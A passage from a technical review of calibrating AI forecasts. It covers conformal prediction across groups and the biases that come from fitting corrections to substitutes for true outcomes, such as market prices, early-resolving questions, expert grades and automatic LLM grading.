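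*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of mixing with a guarantee. The method uses half of the new group's first observations to adjust the predictions and the other half to help set the width of the intervals. The guarantee still holds on average over groups, not for each group.

### Substitutes for outcomes

When true outcomes are unavailable, an analyst can fit the correction to a substitute, but the corrected forecasts will then predict the substitute. If events happen 70% of the time but the substitute records "yes" 85% of the time, a forecast of 84% will score better against the substitute than one of 72%. Using a substitute can also distort the test of a correction. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) shows that judging competing confidence scores by their agreement with an imperfect check can rank them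 in the wrong order.

Market prices are attractive because they are available before the event and are less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome. If a price reflects all the information the AI system has, the forecast with the smallest squared distance from the price also has the best expected Brier score. But prices have biases. In Le's data, political events priced at 75% a week or more before closing happened far more often than that, and a correction fitted to such prices would reproduce this underconfidence.

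Thinly traded markets also leave out more information. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* gave LLM forecasts a combined weight of 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. An AI system that sees the market price before it forecasts may also copy it, in which case close agreement with the market is weak evidence of the system's own calibration.

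Questions that resolve early provide real outcomes, but they are a biased sample. Suppose that 30 of 100 questions about whether something will happen by the end of 2028 will resolve "yes", at times spread evenly over the period. Halfway through, 15 have resolved "yes" and none has resolved "no", because a question can't resolve "no" before the deadline. A correction fitted to the resolved questions would push every forecast towards 100%, although the true base rate is 30%. Using questions with shorter deadlines and waiting for all of them to resolve avoids this error. It introduces a milder one, because the right slope can depend on how far ahead the forecast is made, as it does in prediction markets.

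Expert grades come closest to true outcomes when the task is to judge an answer or a proof, but experts make mistakes. If they mislabel 10% of answers at random, a group of answers that is 90% correct appears 82% correct, and one that is 10% correct appears 18% correct. The fitted slope is then about 30% too low, and the corrected forecasts are too cautious. Lenient or strict experts distort the intercept instead. Having two experts grade the same answers reveals the error rate if their mistakes are independent. The analyst should also draw the answers at random, because experts who choose what to grade may avoid the hardest cases.

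Automatic grading is cheaper, but its errors are less likely to be random. In two of its eight domains, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* counted an answer as correct if the wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. A small LLM graded the borderline cases, and in the main experiment it came from the same family as the model that wrote the answers. Khan and Misri's labels also came from an LLM. A second model agreed with 1,028 of the 1,065 labels, and dropping the other 37 hardly changed the results, but this check can't detect mistakes that both models make.
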